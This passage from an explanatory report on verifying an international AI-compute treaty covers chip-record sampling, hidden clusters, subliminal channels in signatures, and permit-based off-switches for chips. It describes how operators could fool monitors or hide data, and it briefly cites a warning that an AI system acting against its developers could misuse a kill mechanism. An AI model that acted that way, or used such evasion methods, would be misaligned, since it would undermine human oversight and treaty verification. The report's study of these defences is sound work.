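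chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya gives these results:

| Entries checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Close to 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the site, so 300 checks would work as well for a million chips. The verifier can also spread the checks over time. Three checks per message add up to 432 a day, which gives a 98.7% chance of finding a 1% falsehood within one day and a 95% chance of finding a 0.1% falsehood within a week.

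Large violations are easy to catch this way. To finish the forbidden run in 90 days, the operator would need about 12,900 chips at top speed, and so would have to falsify about 13% of the entries. Thirty checks of a single message would have a 98% chance of finding a false entry. This assumes that a check always recognizes a false entry. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

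Random sampling is much less effective when an operator needs to falsify only one entry. For example, an operator could join the records of two different training runs so that only the step at the join is false. In a record of 10,000 steps, 300 random checks would find the join only 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues instead recommend testing every step with a check that takes little compute, such as whether the model suddenly changes by an unusual amount.

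### Chips that send no messages

All of this covers only registered chips. If the operator trains its model elsewhere, every message from the example site can still be true. The rule for silence doesn't help either, because nobody expects a message from an unknown chip.

A hidden cluster could be fairly small. About 3,200 chips running at top speed for a year could complete the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, so 3,200 would be about 0.2% of that year's supply of that model. The chips could also be split among several buildings, since developers are getting better at spreading a training run over distant sites.

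*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of mainly searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could count them as they leave the factory. Owners would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would visit to count them and install cameras. The verifier could then demand to see randomly chosen chips, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for exported ones. If 0.2% had gone missing, 1,500 such checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This works only if the register of chips was complete to begin with, and many chips were sold before anyone kept a register.

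Other checks look for the hidden site itself. At 1,200 watts each, 3,200 chips would draw 3.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. Unusual power use, or heat visible in infrared satellite images, might reveal them, but many ordinary factories use that much electricity. Baker and colleagues note that a state could also build underground or underwater, and they treat satellite images only as a supplement. At known data centers, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

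People may be the best source of evidence about a secret project, because it needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk to a foreign intelligence service or a whistleblower program. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. A secret project would involve far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect that number to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Still, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own monitoring, and an AI treaty would probably depend on those services too.

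Baker and colleagues observe that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the least risky route. If states have no good way to find hidden chips, better messages from declared sites will mainly push violations elsewhere.

### Trials by Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are testing parts of such a system on real hardware. One of them, the engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot reruns AI outputs with a method called DiFR, which tests statistically whether a model produced an output as claimed, even if rounding makes the rerun slightly different. The post gives no results.

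The startup Lucid Computing has published a more detailed plan, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The first tests cover claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them.

Lucid's design resembles the example site on a small scale. An added circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings. Another device limits network traffic and records summaries of it, and the processors attest the software and the model. A separate computer compares all of this with a signed description of the job, then issues a receipt that links to the previous one. The comparison should expose a false job description if it doesn't fit the power readings or the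 traffic.

The research institute will attack the system, using a test plan that it writes and Lucid does not see in advance. The attacks include faked attestation, falsified power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid wants to estimate computing from power use to within 10% and to detect unauthorized moves of the chips and excess network traffic. It promises to fix every serious software flaw the testers find. The project is to last 18 months, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if they are negative. The project plan contains no test results yet.

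A 10% error would be too large for the example site, because it amounts to 87.6 million chip-hours a year, enough for three forbidden runs. Random errors would partly cancel out over many readings, but an operator would look for programs whose computing the method consistently underestimates.

Amodo keeps a progress review of the technology for checking AI work by rerunning it. According to Lucid Computing's summary of the review, the algorithms have advanced well, but work is behind schedule on the security of the computers that do the reruns, the reliable installation of taps, and physical security. Nobody had yet started testing a rerun system by attacking it.

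*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reaches a similar conclusion about checks on AI inference. To be confident that these checks would substantially slow secret training, its author would want at least one of the following: proof that accounts for more than 95% of a site's computing, memory wipes every few minutes, or reruns that leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. Accounting for 95% would still leave the example site with 43.8 million unexplained chip-hours a year, more than one forbidden training run needs.

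Lucid Computing is also offering researchers free use of a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. Its *ai infra field guide* describes one cabinet for testing power, network and physical checks, with no guarantee of GPUs.

Lucid says its European project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and cannot verify anything about undeclared chips. It expects the hardest parts of scaling up from 16 chips to be handling the number of added devices and proving that each is properly installed. The example site has 12,500 servers of the same size. An inspector who spent ten minutes on each would need about 2,080 hours, or a full working year, to check them all once.

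## Keeping secrets out of the messages

The operator also has reason to fear that a signing device from a rival state could leak secrets in its messages. The device receives readings from 100,000 chips, and the operator may not open it to inspect it, because that would count as tampering. The operator therefore wants assurance that each message contains only the agreed status.

### Seismometers on a rival's territory

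Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, met this problem while planning for a ban on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have placed seismometers in the other's country to detect underground explosions. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) explains that the host country might suspect the other side of using the seismometers to spy, and the other side might suspect the host of replacing the data with fakes. The host therefore had to be able to read the data but not forge them, and other countries had to be able to check them too.

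Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer who worked on this problem at Sandia, describes a method with a single secret key in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). For example, an instrument adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit reading and encrypts the resulting 64-bit block. The receiver decrypts the block and accepts it if it ends in 16 zeros. A forger who sends a random block has one chance in 65,536 of success.

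The host can't read the encrypted block without the key, but with the key it could forge readings. The compromise was to give the host each key just after the instrument had used it, so the host could read a message only after the message had left the country. Simmons thought this might be too risky if the message was long.

Public-key cryptography solved this, because one key encrypts and a different one decrypts. The host can have the decryption key in advance and read each message before forwarding it, but can't forge one. Third parties can also check the data without being able to forge it.

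Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, reported a complete solution after nearly two decades of work. The solution links two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. No party has to keep data secret from the others, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. The two signing devices at the example site follow the same principle. Simmons considered only manipulation of the data, so his solution does not cover an instrument that receives false inputs.

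Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) later recommended authenticating data at all critical monitoring stations.

### A flaw in a plan to count missiles

In 1978, the United States considered a way for the Soviet Union to count American Minuteman missiles. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the Soviets would have learned how many missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos, but not which silos held them.

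ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) gives more detail. Trucks would have kept moving 100 missiles and some dummies between the silos. Each silo would have had a sealed unit with a missile sensor and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. When the Soviets queried the units, each would have returned "missile" or "no missile" with a checksum. More than 100 "missile" responses would have shown a violation.

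Other experts had already approved the plan when Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could hide extra information in the checksum. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, so ten hidden bits in each answer could have revealed where the missiles were. The National Security Agency (NSA) accepted that this worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

According to Simmons, the plan's cost kept the United States from using it. One reader of ScienceBlogs doubts that the arms agreement limited Minuteman missiles, and Simmons may have confused them with another type.

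### How a signature can carry a hidden message

Simmons called his discovery the subliminal channel. In his simplest version, the sender has two secret keys, and the same public key decrypts messages encrypted with either. The sender uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the agreed text and has no reason for suspicion. A receiver who knows both secret keys can tell which one the sender used.

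Many signature schemes offer far more than two choices, because the signer picks a new random number for each signature. In the ElGamal scheme, a relative of ECDSA, a hidden message can take the place of this random number. Here is an example with very small numbers:

- The public values are the prime 23 and the base 5. The secret key is u = 7, and the public key is 5⁷, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23.
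- To sign a message m with the random number r, the signer computes x = 5ʳ modulo 23 and then finds y such that m = u·x + r·y modulo 22. The signature is (x, y).
- If the message is 9, then r = 3 gives the signature (10, 9) and r = 5 gives (20, 9).
- Anyone can check a signature by testing whether 5ᵐ equals 17ˣ · xʸ modulo 23. Both signatures pass, because both sides of the equation come to 11.
- A receiver who knows u can compute r = (m − u·x)/y modulo 22, which gives 3 for the first signature and 5 for the second.

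Both signatures are valid, but one hides a 3 and the other hides a 5. With full-sized numbers, a signature can hide a couple of hundred bits. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) extended this work to DSA, the US standard on which ECDSA is modeled.

This method requires the receiver to know the signing key, so the receiver could also forge messages. If other treaty members learned this, they would stop trusting any report from the device.

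A slower method avoids this problem. The device and the rival state share a separate secret, which they use to compute a 16-bit code from any signature. The device keeps making new signatures on the same message until the code matches the 16 bits it has to send. This takes 65,536 tries on average, or a few seconds on a server processor with ECDSA. The signature looks like any other to the operator, who doesn't have the shared secret. Each extra hidden bit doubles the work, so a device 1,000 times slower can still send about six bits in the same time.

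### What 16 bits per message could reveal

At 144 messages a day, 16 hidden bits in each message add up to 288 bytes a day, or about 105 kilobytes a year. At that rate, it would take about 670,000 years to send out an AI model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. But a 256-bit encryption key fits into 16 messages, which take less than three hours to send. If the rival state had already stolen an encrypted copy of the model, it could use the key to decrypt that copy.

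The verifier can tolerate a much larger leak in the opposite case, where the operator smuggles data past the verifier's equipment. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats a few kilobits a second as acceptable. At five kilobits a second, almost 190,000 times the speed of the hidden channel in the signatures, the same model would take over three years to send. The hidden channel may still worry the operator more, because the operator's most valuable secrets can be very short.

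The operator can best protect its secrets by keeping them away from the signing device. A device that receives only hashes and power readings cannot leak an encryption key. MITRE's appraiser examines a machine's memory from inside the protected environment, so it would have access to far more.

The operator can also look for places in the message where the device has a free choice.

| Part of the example message | What the operator can check | Room for hidden data |
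|---|---|---|
| Type, device, rule, session, counter, nonce, public value, previous message, approved list, signature schemes | Everything | None |
| Hashes of the measurements and changes | Everything, if it has the report and the log | None, or 64 bytes if it can't recompute the hashes |
| Status | Everything, if it can run the same program on the same readings | None |
| Signing time and age of the oldest reading | Only whether they are plausible | A few bits |
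| Two signatures | Only whether they are valid | 16 bits or more in each |

Requiring the device to round both times to the nearest ten seconds would remove most of the choice in the fourth row, but the signatures are harder to deal with.

### Signatures with only one valid form

If each message had only one valid signature, the device would have no choice about which signature to send. Ed25519 doesn't guarantee this. Its rules derive the random number from the message and a stored secret, but the operator can't check that the device followed them without knowing the secret. A rigged device could use any number and still produce a valid signature. The versions of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA that use no fresh randomness have the same weakness.

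RSA with fixed padding and BLS, a newer elliptic-curve scheme, each allow only one valid signature per message, but a large quantum computer could break both.

A modified form of LMS, the hash-based scheme with one-time keys, could avoid that problem. An LMS signer's two free choices are the random value it hashes with the message and which unused key it signs with. The treaty could set the random value to the hash of the verifier's nonce and require the device to use its keys in order, and the operator could check both. To produce a second valid signature, the device would then have to find two inputs with the same hash.

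With modified LMS, an operator that could reset the device's memory might be able to forge reports. SLH-DSA avoids this risk but leaves room for hidden bits, so each side would prefer the scheme that protects it better. The site could use modified LMS if the device had memory that nobody could reset.

The device could also hide bits in its public key. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, considers this a minor risk because the key stays the same. But the device at the example site creates new keys after every restart, so frequent restarts should make the operator suspicious.

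### Randomness from both sides

Desmedt proposes that the party who forwards the messages should help choose the random numbers. In arms control, this could be the host country. Applied to the example site, his procedure for signatures would work roughly like this:

1. The device picks a random number and gives the operator a commitment to it, such as a hash.
2. The operator picks its own random number and sends it to the device.
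3. The device combines the two numbers, uses the result to sign the message and reveals its own number.
4. The operator checks that the device used the combined number, and forwards the message only if it did.

The device has to commit to its number before it sees the operator's, so it can't steer the result. Desmedt designed this procedure for the signature scheme of Goldwasser and colleagues, but in ECDSA, revealing the number in step 3 would give away the secret key.

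Elliptic curves allow a different check. The device picks a number a and sends the operator the point a·G, where G is the curve's fixed starting point. The operator replies with a number b, and the device signs with a + b. The operator adds b·G to the point it received to get (a + b)·G, then checks that the signature matches, without learning a. But if a power cut made the device use the same a with two different values of b, the operator would have two equations with two unknowns and could solve them for the secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA have no standard procedure for choosing randomness jointly.

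Desmedt also describes a method without signatures, in which the sender proves that a message is authentic by answering the receiver's random questions. The host passes on the questions and answers, altering them to remove hidden data while keeping the proof valid. The exchange convinces the receiver but leaves it with no proof to show other treaty members later.

In all of these methods, the device can still send one bit by deliberately stopping partway. Desmedt does not count this as a hidden channel because the host notices it.

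The verifier could also send hidden data to the device by choosing a nonce that contains a secret command, such as an order to fake a fault. To prevent this, the operator could generate a random value and give the device only a hash of the nonce and this value. The verifier could not predict the hash, so it could not use it as a command. The operator would then send the random value to the verifier, which would recompute the hash and check that the signed message contains it. The message would still show that it was recent, because nobody could have computed the hash before the verifier sent its nonce.

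### Timing and radio signals

Desmedt warns that a sender can also hide information in small variations in timing. If the device could answer at any millisecond within a ten-second period, it would have 10,000 times to choose from, enough to hide about 13 bits in each message. The operator can remove this channel by storing each message and releasing it at a fixed time, such as exactly 14:20:00. The text should also always be the same length (315 bytes in the example). These rules add only a few seconds of delay.

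The device might also bypass the messages and send signals by radio. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. At that rate, the device would send as much data in one second as it would in 43 days by hiding bits in signatures.

MIRI's defenses against a cheating operator would also work here. The operator could put the device in a metal enclosure and filter its power cable. Tests suggest that some enclosures built to an NSA specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. Inspectors would need a way to open the enclosure to check the device's seals. The operator could also pick one of the sealed spares at random and take it apart, since that device would never go into service.

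### Inspection before a message leaves

*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device for monitoring nuclear warheads. It checks that data come from authentic instruments, signs them and passes them to the host. The host reviews the data before forwarding them to the other side, and can black out parts without making the other side doubt that the data are authentic.

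Cankaya's 2026 design lets the operator check messages more exactly. The verifier's computer sends hashes of the traffic to the operator over an optical link, and the operator forwards each one only if it matches a hash of its own copy of the traffic. Without this check, the verifier's computer could send 32 bytes of encrypted secrets in place of a hash, and the operator couldn't tell because both look random. The operator still can't recompute a signature on the hash, so to keep secrets out of the signature, it must have only one valid form or use jointly chosen randomness.

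An operator that inspects messages can also delay or block them. At the example site, software can do the checks in well under a second, and the 30-second deadline for replies limits any deliberate delay.

The operator could also block a damaging report and claim that it contained hidden data. The verifier should therefore treat a blocked message like any other missing one, and require the operator to keep it for inspectors. Inspectors can check the claim by recomputing every field that has only one correct value. The chain of hashes prevents the operator from substituting a different message. The same records would protect an honest operator from a device that sent faulty messages to make the site look guilty.

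### What honest messages give away

A message with no hidden data can still reveal a lot about the site. A competitor could infer from a rise in chip-hours that a large training run has begun, months before the operator announces a new model. The log of changes shows how often the operator updates its software, and the times of outages could help a saboteur find weak points in the power supply.

Random sampling reduces what the verifier sees. If the operator kept the combined report at the site, the verifier could ask for three entries per message and would receive 432 entries a day instead of 14.4 million.

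Hashes alone do not keep the other entries secret, because each of the verifier's proofs from the hash tree includes the hash of a neighboring entry. Suppose an entry contains only the name of one of 1,000 programs and a running time of up to 600 seconds. There are about 600,000 possible entries, and a rival could hash them all in less than a second to find the right one. The operator can prevent this by adding a 32-byte random value to each entry before the device hashes it. If the device generated these values, it could hide data in them.

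Less detailed reports also reveal less. If an operator rounds its chip-hours to the nearest 1% of the site's capacity, it could hide at most 4.4 million chip-hours a year, or 16% of a forbidden run, even if every rounding went in its favor. Rounding to the nearest 10% would protect the operator's business better, but the operator could then hide more than one whole run.

A different kind of commitment can hide the daily figures and still prove an exact total. To commit to a number v, the operator picks a random number r and computes:

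C = gᵛ · hʳ

Here g and h are public values, and nobody may know which power of g equals h. The random number r hides v completely. Multiplying the commitments to two numbers adds their exponents, so the result is a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. The operator could publish a commitment to each day's chip-hours in June, then at the end of the month reveal only the total of 65 million chip-hours and the sum of the random numbers. The verifier would multiply the 30 commitments to check the total, without learning how much the site computed on any one day.

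The operator would also have to prove that each day's hidden number lies between 0 and 2.4 million chip-hours, the site's daily capacity. Otherwise, it could cover June's gap of 7 million chip-hours with one impossible entry. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the number is in this range without revealing anything else about it. In principle, such a proof could also show that a whole training run followed the rule without revealing the model or the data, but producing it would take many times as much computing as the run itself.

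A large quantum computer could find the power of g that equals h. The old daily figures would stay secret, but the operator could then claim any total it liked. A long-lasting scheme would therefore need commitments that resist quantum computers.

Outages are harder to hide, because the scheme depends on the verifier noticing when messages stop. The operator can keep outsiders from reading the messages by encrypting them after inspection, although anyone watching the network might still notice a gap. The verifier's technical office could keep the exact times to itself and give the treaty body only a daily verdict. Other treaty members would then have to trust that office, or they could receive the full record only when there was a dispute.

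## Chips that stop without a renewed permit

A bad report or a long silence may indicate a problem, but neither stops the machines. If the operator kept inspectors out, the example site could finish a forbidden run in 11.6 days. Some researchers therefore want AI chips that stop automatically. After each report, a chip would have to receive a signed permit in time to keep working, and a verifier with doubts would withhold the next one.

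Inspectors already in the building can cut the power instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the last resort for known sites. Of the eight treaty proposals it compares, four include kill switches and three include permits of this kind. Permits matter most where inspectors can't reach the power switch, for example because the operator turns them away or the verifier has never found the site.

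### Why a permit and not a stop command

Companies that want to stop their own software can use a command. For example, Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). At the example site, however, the owner is the suspect and controls what information reaches the chips, so it could block a stop command. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that withholding permission is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

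Permits use the same signatures as status messages, but in the opposite direction.

| | Status message | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | A device at the site | The verifier or another authority |
| Where the secret key is | In the suspect's building | In the authority's office |
| What a forgery does | Hides a violation | Allows a violation |
| What happens if none arrives | The verifier investigates | The chip stops |

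A chip needs only a public key to check permits, so it holds no secret that would help an operator forge one. Key-extraction attacks like TEE.fail are therefore useless here. To run the chip without a valid permit, the operator has to change how it behaves, for example by disabling the part that checks the signature.

Permits also affect chips that send no status messages. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden cluster would soon become useless if its chips slowed down without regular confirmation from the verifier. This works only for chips that have the mechanism, and most chips already sold lack it unless their owners install new firmware.

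### Offline licensing

This idea is usually called offline licensing, because the chip checks its permit without contacting anyone. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed it in 2024, as did a report on "secure, governable" chips from the Center for a New American Security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanism into three parts: the permit, a meter that tracks use, and an action that limits the chip when the permit runs out.

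The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. A permit that expires at a set time needs a trustworthy clock, which the operator may try to slow down. A permit for a set number of clock cycles avoids this problem, because slowing the chip's clock also slows its computation.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, chose clock cycles for a version that could run on existing chips. Each permit contains a number of cycles, the identity of one chip, a permit number and the regulator's signature. The chip uses it as follows:

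1. At startup, the chip looks in its memory for a permit with a valid signature, its own identity and a higher number than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the number, so that nobody can use the permit again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another permit.

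Petrie's example permit allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in 5.8 days.

A site without an internet connection can still take part. The owner collects the chips' identities, sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and loads the permits the regulator returns.

The chip must record used permits in memory that the owner can't reset, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If a chip had 100 spare bits, used one per permit and worked for five years, each permit would have to last about 18 days. The example site could finish a forbidden run in less time than that. Instead of keeping this record, the chip could send the regulator a new random number each time it starts and accept only a permit containing that number.

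In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that existing chips could support the system within a year. Based on NVIDIA's documentation, the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells licenses that unlock functions on some of its processors. However, Intel's customers have little reason to attack their own processors with laboratory equipment, while an operator bound by a treaty might have one.

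### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single check is a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Every circuit controls some simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction, and works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit has an allowance of zero.
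2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the owner passes to the authority.
3. The authority signs a permit for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the permit is valid, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the circuit stops doing its task, and the chip's results become useless.

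An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without disrupting the tasks they perform. Changing even one circuit with a focused ion beam is delicate work, and each chip would need thousands of such changes. Each circuit uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

Petrie derives these sizes from components that other researchers built, and reports no simulation or test chip for the whole design. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

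The nonces also bring back the problem of hidden data. A chip with 1,000 circuits would send out 16 kilobytes of random-looking numbers at each renewal, or 1.6 gigabytes for the whole example site. A rigged chip could replace these numbers with encrypted secrets. With daily renewals, rigged chips could send out a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters in 44 days. The operator could combine the nonces in a hash tree and send out only the 32-byte root, but each circuit would then need more transistors to check its own path through the tree.

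### Permits that depend on status messages

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier base its confirmation on the chips' workload certificates. At the example site, the authority could issue the next day's permits only if the verifier had accepted the day's status messages and any gaps were within the agreed limits. The chips would only need to check the permits, not the messages.

Suppose each permit lasts from midnight to midnight and the authority sends it out 15 minutes early. The longest delay between a violation and the halt is then:

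longest delay = time to notice + time between sending and start + length of permit

With a 20-minute reporting window, the chips stop at most 24 hours and 35 minutes after a violation begins. The longest delay occurs when a violation begins late in the evening and the next day's permits go out before the verifier has withdrawn its trust. The shortest delay is 35 minutes, and the average is about half a day. Even with the longest delay, the site could complete only 9% of a run of 10²⁶ operations.

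A stock of unused permits would let chips run longer after renewals stop. In Petrie's firmware design, an owner could save permits for later, so he suggests that chips prove they have used the old ones before they get more. Similarly, a chip that received a day's allowance every day for a month but sat idle would have a month's worth left. The authority should therefore replace only what a chip has used, or the circuits should cap the stored allowance at one day's worth.

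The authority also has to know which chip it is enabling. Petrie's security circuits have no secret key, so they can't sign their nonces. An operator could submit nonces from hidden chips and claim they came from registered ones. The number of permits would still limit how many chips could run, and the registered chips left without permits would stop, which the status messages should reveal. The GPU's built-in key could sign the nonces, but then the scheme would again depend on a secret kept inside the operator's building.

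The authority notices a violation quickly only if the violation leads to a bad report or a missing one. If the operator has stolen the signing device's key or feeds the device false readings, the messages look fine, so the authority notices nothing wrong and keeps issuing genuine permits that let the violation continue.

### Who can refuse a permit

An authority that can stop a forbidden training run can also stop a competitor's business or a rival state's research. NVIDIA calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that attackers, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use such a mechanism to disable computers. The paper considers remote enforcement justified only if the expected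 harm from AI is extremely high. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party this power.

The usual way to prevent one party from issuing permits alone is to require several signatures. Petrie mentions a rule under which two-thirds of the approved regulators must sign. However, if k of n parties must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing.

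| Rule | States needed to permit a violation | States needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Six of nine | 6 | 4 |
| All nine | 9 | 1 |

The number of states needed to permit a violation and the number needed to force a shutdown always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes violations harder to permit also makes shutdowns easier to impose. Two rival states have no good option, because if either signature is enough, each can license its own violations, and if both are required, each can shut down the other. A compromise is possible with more states, but four allies among the nine could still shut down the rest.

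Baker and colleagues describe a weaker version, in which the verifier can see permits but not refuse them. A small, known set of the operator's own chips would issue the permits, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. Hidden chips would need permits too, and the verifier could count them. The verifier would lose the power to shut down a rival, but it would also lose the automatic halt and have to rely on inspectors and sanctions again.

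Another way to limit the authority is to change who decides. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people affected by an AI agent pay to support or oppose each renewal. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. For example, five supporters giving 4 units each have a combined weight of 100, while one opponent giving 36 units has a weight of 36. But the model excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is the main reason for proposing a treaty.

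### Stolen and lost keys

A thief with the authority's secret key could sign unlimited permits. The verifier can stop accepting a stolen status key at the next message. But nobody can replace a public key built into a chip's wiring, so every chip with that public key would stay unlocked for as long as it worked.

Petrie recommends keeping the keys in specialized security hardware, requiring several signatures, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using separate keys limits the damage if one is stolen, but the batches may need to be small. If a million chips were divided into ten batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 chips, as many as the example site has.

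Losing the keys would be just as serious, because the chips could never get another permit. Keeping backups in several countries reduces this risk, but each backup could also be stolen. Under the six-of-nine rule, every chip would stop if four states permanently lost their keys.

Breaking the signature algorithm would have the same effect as stealing all the keys at once. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, whose long-term security is in doubt. He suggests giving each chip several types of security circuit, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some without any cryptography. If attackers could forge permits for only a third of the circuits, the other two-thirds would still stop the chip.

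The type without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and each permit has to reveal 50 that the circuit picks at random. Petrie assumes that after five years an attacker has seen half of the secret bits and has to guess about 25 for a new permit. He estimates that this would take about a year at one guess a second. But an attacker who can request new nonces can try a different one each time. The attacker knows half of the bits and guesses the rest correctly half the time, so each requested bit is right with a probability of 3/4. All 50 are right with a probability of (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, which takes about 20 days on average at one try a second. These circuits would need more secret bits or longer waits between tries.

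### When an outage stops the chips

When a cable is cut at an honest site, the verifier normally asks about it. If the chips need renewed permits, the cut could also stop a hospital's AI system. Petrie proposes permits that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Longer permits would also let a violator's chips run longer before they stop.

Suppose the authority restores the full allowance after every accepted status message, and the example site has 5.3 outages a year that last 100 minutes on average.

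| Allowance | Times a year an outage stops an honest site | Share of a 10²⁶ run possible after the last permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.1 | 0.4% |
| 6 hours | 0.13 | 2% |
| 1 day | Close to 0 | 9% |
| 1 week | Close to 0 | 60% |

A one-day allowance seems a reasonable compromise for this site, although a war or a major storm could cut the site off for longer. A site with a million chips could complete 86% of the run in a day, so it would need a shorter allowance.

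Chips could also slow down instead of stopping. In RAND's scheme, as Ansari describes it, a GPU without a valid permit falls to 1% of normal performance. The forbidden run would then take more than three years, but for a service that needs the whole site, the slowdown would be almost as bad as a complete halt.

O'Gara and colleagues mention a more selective option, in which the chip limits only one function, such as communication with other chips. Training needs this communication much more than most customer-facing services do. However, Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so slower links may not prevent training for much longer.

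*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that unplugging a whole data center could harm important computing unrelated to AI, and recommends keeping AI and non-AI computing apart. The same separation could protect essential AI services. If 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips had permits lasting several months, they could run a hospital's system at full speed through a long outage. The operator could still use those chips for something else, but they could do no more forbidden computing than the whole site at 1% speed. The parties would have to agree in advance which services deserve such permits.
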